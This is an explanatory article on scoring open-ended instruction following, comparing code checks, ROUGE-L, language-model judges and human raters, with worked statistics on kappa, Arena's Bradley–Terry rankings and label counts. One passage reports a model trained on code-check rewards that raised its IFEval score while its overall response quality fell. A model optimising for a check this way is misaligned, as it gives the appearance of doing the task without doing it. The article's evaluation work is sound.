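# Combining automatic scoring and human judgement to evaluate open-ended instruction following in language models

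## Open-ended instructions and the ways to score responses

Open-ended instruction following means doing what a user asks when many different responses would be acceptable, such as drafting a polite refusal or explaining inflation to a ten-year-old. Most requests to chatbots seem to be of this kind. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model (the kind of AI system behind a chatbot) to sort short English queries from real chat logs. The model classified 26,070 queries as open-ended, meaning they have many plausible answers and no single correct one, and 8,817 as closed.

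Open-ended instructions have no answer key like those used to mark responses to closed queries, so evaluators rely on automatic scorers and human raters. Automatic scorers, which score responses without a person, are cheap but systematically biased. Raters score or compare responses, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. A combined evaluation uses both, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to do when their results differ.

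Suppose a user types: "Write a note asking my upstairs neighbour to turn the music down at night. Use fewer than 40 words." The request, or task, is to write the note. The word limit is a constraint, a condition that the response must meet. One good response would be: "Hi Sam, the walls here are thin and I start work at six. Could you lower the volume after ten on weekdays? Thank you so much!" Another would be: "Hello! Great taste in songs, but my bedroom sits right below your speakers. Would quieter evenings be possible? Happy to chat over coffee. Flat 3." Both are polite, ask for the right thing and are well under 40 words, but they have no words in common.

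### Four sources of scores

A code check is a short program that tests a constraint, for example by counting the words in the note. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IFEval from 25 types of constraint that code can test, such as a minimum number of sentences. They contrast these with "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. An empty response would pass the note's limit of fewer than 40 words, because a code check doesn't test whether the response fulfils the request. A model can therefore get better at meeting constraints while its responses get worse overall. When Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a model with code checks as the reward, its IFEval score rose from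 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the whole response, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Text overlap measures how many words a response shares with a reference answer written in advance. The usual metric, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It takes as little effort to run as a code check, apart from the work of obtaining the references. But if the first note above is the reference, the second note scores zero, while a copy of the first with "lower" changed to "raise" matches 25 words out of 26. More references help only somewhat. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, scored five small models on 11,528 Reddit questions, using all the direct human replies to each question as references (the median was 14). The models' answers scored between 17% and 22% on ROUGE-L, while answers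 taken from a different question scored about 12%. So the metric separates on-topic answers from off-topic ones, but the ranking of the five models changed from one overlap metric to the next.

A judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score a response or to pick the better of two. It needs no reference answer and can consider tone and relevance, so it can assess how well a response meets the request. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, estimated that a full run with GPT-4 as judge cost about USD 100 and took 15 to 20 minutes. They considered this much faster than human evaluation but not much cheaper. Judges also have biases. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, report that GPT-4 favoured longer texts. Averaging more verdicts from the same judge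 will not remove such a bias.

A rater reads the note and decides whether it serves its purpose. One rater's verdict on one response is a human label, and evaluators often merge several into a pooled label by majority, mean or median. Raters can respond to anything in the text that a user would care about, and the other sources are meant to approximate their verdicts. However, human labels are slow to collect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, estimates that it takes days with crowd workers and weeks with experts. Raters also differ in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels for each example and found that raters often disagreed about which of two good responses was better.

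### From overlap metrics to judges

Early tests of instruction following reused traditional language tasks that already had reference answers. Researchers scored responses with exact matching or ROUGE, largely because these overlap metrics were readily available. As prompts came to look more like real requests, some researchers moved to human evaluation, though Lou and colleagues note that the expense limited most of them to a small subset of the benchmark. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), for example, researchers wrote 252 instructions modelled on practical uses, and each rated the responses to their own instructions on a four-level scale.

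*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from 70% when the models compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Language-model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43% by then, and overlap metrics remained in use. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people, so most papers that used a judge gave readers no way to tell how far to trust it on the task in question.

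### What the score is an estimate of

Evaluators usually want to know how people would judge a model's responses over a defined set of prompts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, express this as the probability $\theta$ that people judge a response correct. For an open-ended prompt, "acceptable" is a better word than "correct", but the quantity is the same.

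Their definition assumes that raters agree, or that a fixed rule resolves their disagreements. This is a stronger assumption for open-ended prompts than for most others. If two of three raters accept the neighbour's note, it passes under a majority rule but fails under a unanimity rule, so the same model's score depends on the rule. The score also depends on the set of prompts. About 58% of the open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected involve creative writing, and a test set made up of requests for explanations would estimate a different quantity.

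### A table of 200 responses

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model has answered 200 prompts, and every response has a pooled human label (accept or reject) and a judge's verdict (pass or fail). Responses scored both ways form a calibration set, which an evaluator can use to measure the judge's errors.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Raters reject | 24 | 56 | 80 |
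| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The human score is 120/200, or 60%. The raw judge score, the share of responses the judge passes before any correction for its errors, is 132/200, or 66%. The judge wrongly passed 24 responses and wrongly failed 12. These 36 mistakes partly cancel, leaving 12 extra passes, which account for the 6-point gap.

The judge's sensitivity, the share of accepted responses that it passes, is 108/120 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of rejected responses that it fails, is 56/80 = 0.70. The judge is lenient because it passes most good responses but also three in ten bad ones.

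Judge and raters agree on 108 + 56 = 164 responses, or 82%. That sounds high, but two sources that both say yes most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. In the notation of *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely judges match human scores,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If raters accepted 60% of responses at random and the judge independently passed 66% at random, they would agree on

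$$P_e = 0.60 \times 0.66 + 0.40 \times 0.34 = 0.532$$

of them. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.532)/(1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual verbal labels, which *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) repeats, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything from 0.6 up is "substantial". These labels are only conventions. In the data behind *Judge's Verdict*, pairs of humans averaged 0.80.

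Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, criticise kappa as a way to choose judges because it shifts with the mix of good and bad responses. If the same judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, scores a stronger model whose responses raters accept 90% of the time, agreement rises to 88%, yet kappa falls to about 0.47 because chance agreement has risen to 77%. The judge is as good as before, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same because each is calculated from only one row of the table. A similar effect appears in real data from *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks. Two judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items, but kappa was only 0.717 because both judges passed more than 80% of the items.

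Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It can be used with more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales. Krishnappa and colleagues report values of 0.85 or more for three judges scoring on a scale from 1 to 5.

Correlation cannot replace either measure. A judge that scores every response exactly one point below the raters correlates with them perfectly but never agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* therefore uses correlation only as a first filter and then applies kappa.

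### Single responses and whole models

Everything computed from the table except the two overall scores concerns item-level agreement, which is how often two sources of scores agree on single responses or pairs. People who run evaluations often care more about model-level agreement, which is how similarly the two sources rank whole models. Neither kind of agreement implies the other.

Whether a judge ranks models correctly depends on how evenly its errors fall across them, so a judge with higher item-level agreement can still get the order wrong. Suppose raters accept 60 of model A's 100 responses and 50 of model B's. One judge wrongly fails 20 acceptable responses from each model and makes no other mistakes. Its item-level agreement is 80%, and it ranks the models correctly, with scores of 40 and 30. A second judge makes only 12 mistakes, all by passing responses from model B that should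 fail. Its item-level agreement is 94%, but it puts B ahead, 62 to 60.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this by having 48 judges (ten language models prompted in four ways each, plus eight models trained to output quality scores) rank 63 models. They compared the results with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. Judges that did better on single items were not always better at ranking models. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, on a scale from −1 (every pair of models in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order).

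Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a preregistered test of a conclusion many people have drawn from work of this kind, that a judge can be poor on single items and still rank models well. Five recent models re-judged 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models. All five judges had low item-level agreement with the users' votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, though some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each comparison had only one user's vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, still ranked the nine models almost as the voters did, each with a tau of 0.89, or 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17, or 15 pairs in the wrong order. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 across the five judges, but it was 0.67. Some judges that are poor on single items therefore do rank models well,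 but human labels are needed to find out which.

### Four ways of combining the sources

Evaluators can report the sources side by side, test one against the other, correct one with the other, or divide the items between them.

Reporting judge and human scores side by side takes the least work. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of how well models describe young children's nonverbal interactions, gives both scores for 31 responses from each of two models. The human annotators credited the responses with 4.8 percentage points more of the reference content than the judge did, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 10.7. The judge may therefore be slightly harsh, but the sample is too small to be sure. Similar averages can also hide disagreement about which responses are better. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that GPT-4's correctness scores for whole models differed from the raters'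 by only 1.3 points on average. Yet on English tasks with long answers, GPT-4 ordered pairs of responses as people did just 58% of the time, even with a reference answer in its prompt.

Testing a judge means building a table like the one above and deciding whether the judge is good enough to use, which it sometimes isn't. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), a model and expert instructors assessed AI-written responses in a large mathematics course and agreed in 55.3% of cases, averaged over correctness, relevance and completeness.

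The same table can also be used to correct the judge's scores. A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 gives a raw score of 66% when the human score is 60%, so an evaluator who knows both rates can work backwards from 66% to 60%, as Lee and colleagues do. The judge does not have to be very good, but its error rates must be known and must hold for the responses that no person has read.

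The last option is to give each source the part of the work it suits. For the neighbour's note, code would count the words and a judge or a rater would assess the tone. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, tested such a split on pairs of responses, where the scorer had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. On length, format and keyword constraints, code was right 60.6% of the time and a judge 31.5%. On style and content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. (Scores could fall below 50%, presumably because a scorer got no credit for giving both responses the same verdict.) Code and judge together reached 58.1% overall, against 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the judge alone. Work can also be split between machines and people. For the mathematics course, *AI Meets Mathematics Education* suggests that automatic scoring could filter out the clearly unacceptable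 responses and leave instructors to assess relevance, tone and pedagogical fit.

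## Collecting human judgements

Every way of combining automatic judges with human raters needs some human labels. To collect them, an evaluator has to choose the prompts, the raters, the question to ask and the number of labels.

### Prompts and raters

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the voting website described above, has no preset prompts, so visitors type whatever they like (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The prompts are fresh and varied, but they depend on who visits. By January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

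Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted a harder set of instructions because they were building *IF-RewardBench* to test judges. They started with about 24,600 instructions, used a language model to keep the clear and complex ones, and removed by hand any that were ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge. The final 842 instructions contain an average of 5.4 constraints each. A model will probably do worse on these than on everyday requests, so its score is a poor estimate of how satisfied ordinary users would be.

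Raters judge best when they know what the user wanted. Arena's voters know this because they wrote the prompts themselves. Similarly, in *KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), fifteen experts with at least a year of experience in natural language processing research read a model's answer to a research question, told the model how to revise it, and rated each revision. Wen and colleagues' raters judged responses to other people's instructions, so they worked from a written list of constraints.

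Crowdworkers, whom evaluators hire online for small tasks, are easier to find than experts but less reliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how well crowdworkers matched human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Their mean Krippendorff's alpha with the coders was 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models. If the same holds for instruction following, crowdworkers hired to check a language-model judge could give worse labels than the judge. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared sources of sentiment labels and found that expert labels were the best, but its one expert was available for only part of the work.

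### Four forms of question

| Question to the rater | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is this response acceptable? | How often the model is good enough | Differences between two good or two bad responses |
| Which of these two is better? | Relative quality on the same prompt | Whether either is good enough, and by how much one wins |
| How good is this, from 1 to 5? | Degrees of quality | Differences in how raters use the scale |
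| Does it meet each of these criteria? | Which conditions the model fails | Anything not on the list, and how serious each failure is |

Arena uses comparisons because it is hard to get a large, changing crowd to apply one scoring standard, as Chiang and colleagues point out. Raters on a small project can learn a shared scale, but scales shift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

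Ratings and comparisons can also give different answers about the same material. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) had participants assess two sets of annotations, one by a person and one by an AI system. Participants agreed with both sets about equally often when scoring them sentence by sentence. When they chose between the annotators, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the person and 32.7% had no preference. The study attributes the preference for the AI to its style and structure, which the sentence-by-sentence questions didn't cover.

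A checklist is the most informative form of judgement for someone trying to fix a model. For the neighbour's note, the checklist might cover whether the note is polite, whether it asks for quieter music at night and whether it has fewer than 40 words. Wen and colleagues score a response by the share of its constraints that it meets, so a polite 41-word request for quieter music at night and a polite 30-word note about the weather would both get two out of three, even though only the request is useful.

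To avoid ranking responses on such scores, Wen and colleagues count one response as better only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Two annotators then reviewed each pair, looking for cases where both responses broke a constraint to different degrees, or where the response ranked lower was better written. Only 71.2% of the pairs passed both reviews.

### Winning without being acceptable

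Suppose one model writes to the neighbour, "Turn it down at night or I'm calling the police", and another writes, "I like music too!" Most raters would prefer the first because it at least makes the request, but few users would send either.

Chen and colleagues describe this with two quality scores, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and a threshold $r$ that a response must reach before the voter accepts it. The voter rejects both responses when

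$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the one with the higher score. If $r$ is 6 and the two notes are worth 4 and 2, neither is acceptable. A survey that forces a choice would still record a win for the first note, and a model that always wrote such notes could have a win rate of 100% against a weak enough opponent. The reverse also happens, since a perfectly good response can lose to a better one.

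Arena lets voters say "both are bad", so Chen and colleagues could study voters' threshold for an acceptable answer separately from their ranking of the models. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. Voters became harder to satisfy but still preferred the same models. On average 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for a given pair the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

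The same voters became harsher too, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in the crowd doesn't fully explain the rise. The study identifies voters by network address, though, and several people can share one. The rise also persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for language and seven measures of prompt difficulty, but the log contains no prompt text, so they can't rule out subtler changes in the prompts.

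An evaluator who asks raters "is this acceptable?" therefore shouldn't compare this year's ratings with last year's. Having the same raters judge both models in the same period, with some old responses mixed in as a fixed reference, is safer. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this: they estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

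### Arena's votes and the Bradley–Terry model

An Arena visitor types a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the left response, the right response, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

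A plain win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $b_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j))}$$

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 70 of 100. The strength gap that gives a 60% chance of winning is ln(60/40), or 0.41, and the gap for 70% is ln(70/30), or 0.85. So A should be 1.25 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, even without any direct votes between them.

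Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 65 of 100 votes. No three strengths can match all three results, so the fitting procedure picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The fitted chances are 55% for A over B, 65% for B over C and 70% for A over C. A's estimated lead over B has shrunk because of votes that didn't involve B. This is reasonable if one number can describe a model's strength, but less so if A is better than B at poems and worse at emails, because then the result depends on the mix of prompts.

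The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between models' strengths, so adding 10 to every strength would leave the predicted win probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether even the top-ranked model's responses are acceptable.

Chiang and colleagues had the site draw pairs of models more often where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. They weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of selection, so that frequently drawn pairs would not dominate the fit. They also accounted for uncertainty in the rankings by defining a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Arena has since extended the statistical model to adjust for response style.

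### Arena's position in 2026

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put its total at over 3 million votes. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Its launch announcement, *AI Evaluations*, reported over 2 million votes a month. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

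Arena now earns money from labs whose models it ranks. In the launch announcement, it promised that all models would go through the same process regardless of commercial interest. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the withheld votes.

The more specific worry is private testing. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a lab can test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, receive the results privately and choose which to release. Suppose a lab tests five equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. By luck alone, the highest of the five win rates will be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. Arena labels such a model's score preliminary until it has enough votes cast after the release, which should remove most of that advantage if the final score relies on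 the new votes. Arena also shares the test conversations with the lab to help it improve its models, so a lab that tests more versions learns more about what Arena's voters like. The preliminary label does not remove this second advantage.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having an unstated policy favouring selected labs. It said that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any lab could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, but acknowledged that larger labs submit more. Large labs therefore still get more information under equal rules. A careful reader would treat Arena's ranking as good evidence of its voters' preferences, but weaker evidence of people's preferences in general.

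### How many labels

For a win rate $p$, the number of independent comparisons needed for a margin of error $e$ at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $e$ = 0.05, this gives about 384 labels. The margin is 9.8 points with 100 comparisons and 3.1 points with 1,000, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model. A 1-point margin takes 9,604 comparisons. Acceptance rates far from 50% require fewer labels. If about 90% of a model's responses are acceptable, 139 labels are enough for a 5-point margin.

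For many purposes, 384 comparisons are too few. If raters truly prefer model A 55% of the time, 384 comparisons have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant lead. For an 80% chance, an evaluator needs about 780. If the win rate excludes ties and "both are bad" votes, the evaluator must collect more votes to make up for them. For example, if 30% of votes are indecisive, it takes about 550 votes to get 384 decisive ones.

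### More prompts or more raters

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but three raters comparing the same two responses are partly repeating each other. If $k$ raters judge each prompt and the correlation between two raters' verdicts is $\rho$, then $N$ labels are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take two evenly matched models and raters who agree with each other 80% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. If an evaluator spends 384 labels on 128 prompts with three raters each, they are worth about 175 independent labels, and the margin grows from 5 points to 7.4.

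When the goal is a model's overall score and new prompts are easy to obtain, it is best to collect one label per prompt on as many prompts as possible. Extra raters can't make up for a small set of prompts. With 128 prompts, the margin of error is 8.7 points with one rater per prompt and would still be 6.7 points with an unlimited number of raters. The labels should also come from many people, because 384 labels from one rater would estimate only that person's preferences.

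Extra raters are worth paying for when the verdict on each response matters. In a calibration set, for instance, mistakes in the human labels look like mistakes by the judge. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. This reasoning applies only when there is a correct verdict. If half of all users like jokes in a note to the neighbour and half don't, more raters will measure the split more precisely but won't resolve it. Extra raters also make sense when good prompts are scarce, as in specialist fields.

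A cheap compromise is to collect one label for every item and a second for a random subset. Xu and colleagues did this in KIWI, where most of the 1,260 revisions have one rating and a second person re-rated 65. The subset doesn't improve the main score much, but it shows how noisy the labels are.

### Blinding, order, training and cost

Raters who know which company's model wrote a response may let their opinion of the company affect their ratings. KIWI's raters never saw which model they were using. On Arena, a response can reveal which model wrote it by naming the model's maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained such names.

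Some raters may also favour whichever response comes first. Randomising the order doesn't stop this, but it prevents either model from benefiting systematically. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of judges on questions about long videos, three annotators compared each pair of answers, with the intended answer in a random slot. The annotators showed no position preference, but the judges did. About 10% of the annotators' questions were trivial ones included as attention checks, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who failed one.

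Studies vary in how much they train raters. Xu and colleagues ran a paid trial with 22 people, 15 of whom went on to the main study. They told raters to use their own judgement in choosing between "good", "neutral" and "bad", because they wanted to know whether each response had helped the person rating it. They also required a comment explaining each rating, and later used these comments to work out why the models had failed.

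Wen and colleagues wanted labels that different people would reproduce, so they used a much stricter procedure. They recruited 22 students and graduates, who had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Where a source benchmark came with code to test the constraints, that code checked the responses. Otherwise, two raters independently decided whether the response met each constraint and briefly explained why. An inspector then reviewed every response on which the raters disagreed and about a third of the rest, and settled the disagreements by discussion. Annotators rechecked these verdicts during the review of pairs described above. All the responses to a given instruction came from the same model, which kept differences in writing style from influencing the comparison.

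The cost of collecting human judgements varies less than the procedures do. KIWI paid an average of $25 an hour and cost $2,240, or about $1.80 per rated revision, including the time raters spent writing instructions. IF-RewardBench cost about $15,000, or $2.50 for each of its 6,011 responses. PlaylistEval paid its annotators $8.23 an hour for 87 hours of work, or about $720 in total. At KIWI's hourly rate, 384 comparisons of five minutes each would cost $800.

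### How often raters agree

| Dataset | Raters | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | Experts | Which response is better? (ties excluded) | 81% |
| KIWI (2024) | Language-processing researchers | Did the revision follow the instruction? | 80% |
| IF-RewardBench (2026) | Trained students and graduates | Does the response meet this constraint? | 92%, kappa 0.67 |

The MT-Bench agreement figure, from a 2023 set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, leaves out ties, which are probably the hardest pairs for people to judge. Agreement over all pairs would be lower. KIWI's figure merges "neutral" with "bad", and its margin of error is about 10 points either way because only 65 items were re-rated. Around half of KIWI's ratings were "good", so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6.

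IF-RewardBench's kappa is only a little higher, even though its raw agreement of 92% is much higher. Raters found that responses met most of the constraints (about three-quarters in the final dataset), which makes chance agreement high. Wen and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.87 from the later recheck, but this is weaker evidence of human agreement because the people rechecking could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them.

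Chiang and colleagues conclude that Arena's crowdsourced votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. But Arena's voters are a favourable case, because they choose to take part and judge answers to their own questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a low alpha for hired crowdworkers, which is a reason to measure agreement separately for each group of raters.

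Agreement between annotators also depends on how much each annotation has to cover. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a model should use remembered user preferences, asked two annotators to select every acceptable reply from a set of candidates. They chose exactly the same replies in 62% of 400 situations. This measure is strict because a difference over one candidate counts as disagreement about the whole set.

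The same study includes an extreme example of how the mix of answers affects kappa. In one check of the materials, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. With only one rejection, the check gives almost no information about whether the annotators would notice the same faults. To find that out, an evaluator has to include more responses that deserve rejection.

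## Choosing automatic scorers

Automatic scorers do most of the scoring in a combined evaluation. The neighbour's note, which must be fewer than 40 words, shows what each kind of automatic scorer can detect.

### Code checks

A code check for the word limit returns 1 if the note is short enough and 0 otherwise. IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built from such checks, has 541 prompts with up to three constraints each. A program can check all 25 types of constraint, which include required or forbidden words, the number of paragraphs, capital letters, the language of the response and a fixed closing phrase.

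When a prompt has several constraints, evaluators can score each constraint separately or the prompt as a whole. An example in UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, a public implementation of the benchmark, checks for the absence of commas, a required number of highlighted sections and a required number of words. A response that passes two of these checks adds two passes out of three to the constraint-level score but fails at the prompt level, where every constraint must hold. In 2023 GPT-4 got 83.6% at the constraint level and 76.9% at the prompt level, so an "IFEval score" without a stated level is ambiguous.

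Models often add conversational text before and after an answer. Suppose a response opens with "Here is a friendly note you could leave for your neighbour:", gives the 26-word note to Sam quoted earlier, and ends with "Let me know if you want it firmer." A strict check tests the response unchanged, and this one fails because it has 45 words. A loose check tests eight versions, made by keeping or removing the first line, the last line and the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, and passes the response if any version passes. This response passes the loose check because removing its first line leaves 34 words.

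Loose scoring can also pass a response that should fail. For example, a 45-word note spread over several lines is over the limit, but it would pass if the check dropped a long enough opening line. Zhou and colleagues therefore report loose scores alongside strict ones. In their tests, loose scoring raised prompt-level accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 S, a Google model. Strict scoring makes sense when the response goes straight into another program. In a chat, loose scoring is closer to what matters, because the user can copy the note and leave the rest.

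By 2025 IFEval had become too easy, with even some very small models scoring above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only IFEval's 25 types. It has 58 new types, attached to 300 unreleased prompts from real chat logs, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. IFBench is scored the same way as IFEval, but leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

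Some of that drop must come from difficulty, since Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding IFEval's constraint types to the training data improved scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. An evaluator who relies on code checks should write some new constraint types, because a model's developers may have trained it on the public ones.

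New code checks bring new edge cases, which someone has to settle before the checks are objective. For example, one IFBench constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. The note to Sam has one statement, one question and "Thank you so much!", so it passes only if the code counts the exclamation as declarative.

Some responses meet every constraint without doing the task. *Jais 2* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a partial remedy in which a response gets zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, regardless of the constraints it meets. A fluent response on the wrong subject would still get full marks if it met every constraint.

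### Text overlap

ROUGE-L turns the longest shared sequence of words into a score. If that sequence has $L$ words, the response has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, then

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and $F$ is the usual score. Take this 16-word reference: "Hi Sam, could you turn the music down at night? The walls are thin. Thank you!"

A good response might be: "Hello! I hear your speakers through the ceiling. Would you keep the volume low after ten?" It also has 16 words, but the longest shared sequence has only two words ("you", then "the"). $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 2/16, or 0.125.

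A useless response might read, "Hi Sam, the music at night is great. Thank you!" Eight of its ten words appear in the reference in the same order, so $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.62, about five times the good note's score.

Overlap works better when a good answer can take few forms. In 2024 Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested this on 300 prompts from 20 tasks, some of which called for a word or two and others for free text. They used pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that a scorer orders as the raters did, where "equal" is one of the possible orders. The results for English were:

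| Scorer | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 without one | 0.68 | 0.50 |

On short answers, ROUGE-L was nearly as good as the judge and cost almost nothing. But it could give a wrong answer a high score when most of the words matched the correct one. One task asked whether sentence B entails, contradicts or is neutral towards sentence A, and the response "B contradicts A" got two-thirds of the marks when the correct answer was "B entails A".

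Across all the English tasks, raters gave equal scores to about 56% of pairs, so a scorer that called every pair a tie would have had a pairwise accuracy of about 0.56. If ties were as common among the long answers, neither scorer did much better than that on them. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning, as represented by a language model, rather than by their spelling, reached 0.54 on long answers.

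The models in that study are long out of date, and later judges have done better, but overlap metrics are still weak on open-ended prompts. Krishnappa and colleagues' 2026 results on Reddit questions, described above, show the same problem with newer models.

### What to put in a judge's prompt

A judge's prompt tells it what to look for and how to answer. For the neighbour's note, it might be:

> A user asked for the note described below. Rate the response from 0 (useless) to 5 (ready to send). Consider whether it asks for less noise at night and how the neighbour would take it. Ignore the length. Give your reason in one sentence, then the score.

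The user's request and the response follow, and a short program reads the number at the end of the judge's output. The judge is told to ignore length because code has already counted the words.

This prompt scores one response at a time. A pairwise prompt shows the judge two responses and asks which is better, and the evaluator turns the verdicts into a win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win. Single scores are easier to reuse, because adding a model doesn't require judging the others again. But they often fail to separate responses. On Doostmohammadi and colleagues' three-point scale, GPT-4 gave equal scores to 52% of pairs. A pairwise prompt makes the judge more likely to choose between responses, but comparing every model with every other takes many verdicts. Ten models require 45 comparisons per test prompt. Comparing each model with one fixed baseline reduces this to ten, but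 the scores then depend on the baseline.

#### Reference answers

A reference can help both judges and overlap metrics. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps judges. Their benchmark has 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, and each instruction has a human-written response. They tested the judges on a separate set of 438 instructions with 1,752 response pairs, each judged by four people. Agreement here means how often a scorer's choice matched the most common verdict among three of the four people, averaged over the four possible groups of three.

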